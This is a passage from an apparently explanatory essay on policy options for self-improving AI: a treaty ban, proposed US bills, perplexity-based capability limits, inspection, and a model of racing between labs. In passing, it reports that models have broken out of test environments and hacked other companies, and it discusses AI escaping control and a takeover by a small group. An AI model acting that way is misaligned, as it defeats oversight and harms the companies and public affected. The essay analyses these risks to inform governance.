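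The treaty's chip limits would become less effective as algorithms improved, like the limit in Hibbard's draft law, so the treaty also has to restrict research, which is far harder to police than factories. A ban would have to last until someone learned how to make a superintelligence safe, and no one knows when that might be. The treaty also carries some risk of war, since a country that refused to sign might respond to an attack on its data centres as it would to any other attack.

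A supporter of a ban could answer that now is the easiest time to start one, because few factories can make the best chips and few buildings hold large numbers of them. A ban that worked for only ten years would still leave ten more years for safety research. The value of that time depends largely on how likely disaster is without a ban. People who put the risk at 2% will judge the delay to new medicines very differently from people who put it at 98%.

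OpenAI now accepts part of this case. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They add that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it were perfectly aligned. But they think it is imperative to keep building more intelligent AI in the meantime, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop well before the point where humans lose control.

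### The rules on offer

Most of the concrete proposals assume that companies will go on building. None of them was law on 5 December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies; allow limits on the growth of capabilities | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Discussion draft of 2 December |
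| MONITOR Act | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | A regulator in the Commerce Department, using independent testers | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Set up evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department, using independent testers | Revised House bill |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Stop at agreed levels until safeguards are good enough | Each company, by its own commitment | Proposal of 30 November |
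| Anthropic's call for pacing | Give the world the option of slowing down together | Undecided | Call by its chief executive, without an agreement |

The SAFE AI Act is the bill most relevant to self-improvement, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as the first to address the subject directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on development inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which in practice would let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would test a model before a company used it internally.

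The rule on internal use closes an important gap. A laboratory can use a model to build the next one without releasing it, so a rule that applies only at release could leave several rounds of self-improvement unregulated. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the MONITOR Act requires a licence when a company wants to release a model. That would protect customers from a dangerous product more reliably than it would slow self-improvement inside the company.

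Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, sponsor the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and points to models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. The bill would add civil penalties and let states pass stricter laws. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden state laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

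The bill's worst problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The bill would also have to pass first, and Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

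The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill, deals only with emergencies. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Two members of the House announced it in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). This ability would help against a system that has visibly gone wrong, but only if someone notices in time.

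Anthropic has also written its own bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible and has promoted them openly since June.

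A rule that lets officials act only on an imminent risk of killing 50 people is poorly suited to self-improving AI. In a chain of forty models, each slightly better than the last at designing its successor, perhaps no single step creates such a risk. Officials could act only near the end of the chain, when the systems would be hardest to stop.

### A limit measured in perplexity

OpenAI's proposal needs a way to measure how capable a system is. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a text has *N* pieces (words or parts of words) and the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of *p*₁ the first time, *p*₂ the second time, and so on, then

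$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Loss, the figure laboratories usually quote, is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, and perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

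Unlike a limit on computing power, the measure reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, so it would avoid the weakness in Hibbard's fixed limit. Another advantage is that laboratories already use it to forecast how strong a model will be.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that the aim should be to avoid self-improvement without human oversight. But loss describes a model only after the first stage of training, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push laboratories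 to do more reinforcement learning instead.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models did overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap (range 16 to 34). Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to those companies, because under a cap they would put far more effort into everything it didn't cover.

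A larger gap in a perplexity limit is that it restricts replacing the model but not rewriting the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-editing program, made its gains without changing its model, so the model's perplexity stayed the same. This gap may be tolerable if scaffold improvements run out quickly, as they have so far.

OpenAI also expects the limits to loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That seems too harsh if companies have to prove their safeguards before each step, but it is fair if they also decide what counts as proof.

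### Inspectors, rivals and the power of a single builder

Every proposal except a company's bare promise depends on someone being able to check what builders are doing. Inspectors can count chips, and satellites can photograph data centres. It is harder to check whether human oversight is "meaningful". An engineer who approves 300 of an AI's decisions a day is technically overseeing it, but an inspector would have to find out how many of those decisions the engineer understood.

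Checking also takes staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal to require approval before companies release a model, and concludes that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It also questions the plan to create a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading laboratories and the government might do the work faster and more independently itself. This is an argument for acting while the threshold is high, because a few hundred inspectors could watch five companies closely but not ten thousand owners of moderately sized clusters.

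How much the checking matters depends on how dangerous a race is. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked this out for a simple case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some level of skill and gives up part of its speed for safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fastest team wins, and if it chose a safety level of *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in skill, and *e* the enmity between teams. Enmity is 0 if a team is just as happy to see its rival win safely, and 1 if it finds that as bad as a disaster. When the teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses

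$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The chance of disaster is then 80%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead reduces it to 60%.

This helps to explain why a national project both attracts and alarms people. Merging a country's laboratories could widen its lead, but announcing a race for dominance could increase enmity abroad. In the model, teams that know each other's skill also take more risks than teams that know nothing, which is an argument against transparency. Pachocki conceded that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But the model does not include treaties or inspectors,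 and nobody can enforce a shared limit without sharing measurements.

The model also leaves out what the winner does afterwards. If a small group used a perfectly obedient AI to take over the world, that would count as a safe victory. Suppose a race carries a 30% chance of disaster and a single project only 10%. If abuse of power by the project's owners would be just as bad as a disaster, the single project is safer only if the chance of such abuse is below about 22%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of these numbers. Forethought's researchers worry most about abuse of power, while supporters of a joint project think a single project would greatly reduce the chance of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares would put that chance close to 100% either way, in which case it hardly matters whether the owners can be trusted.
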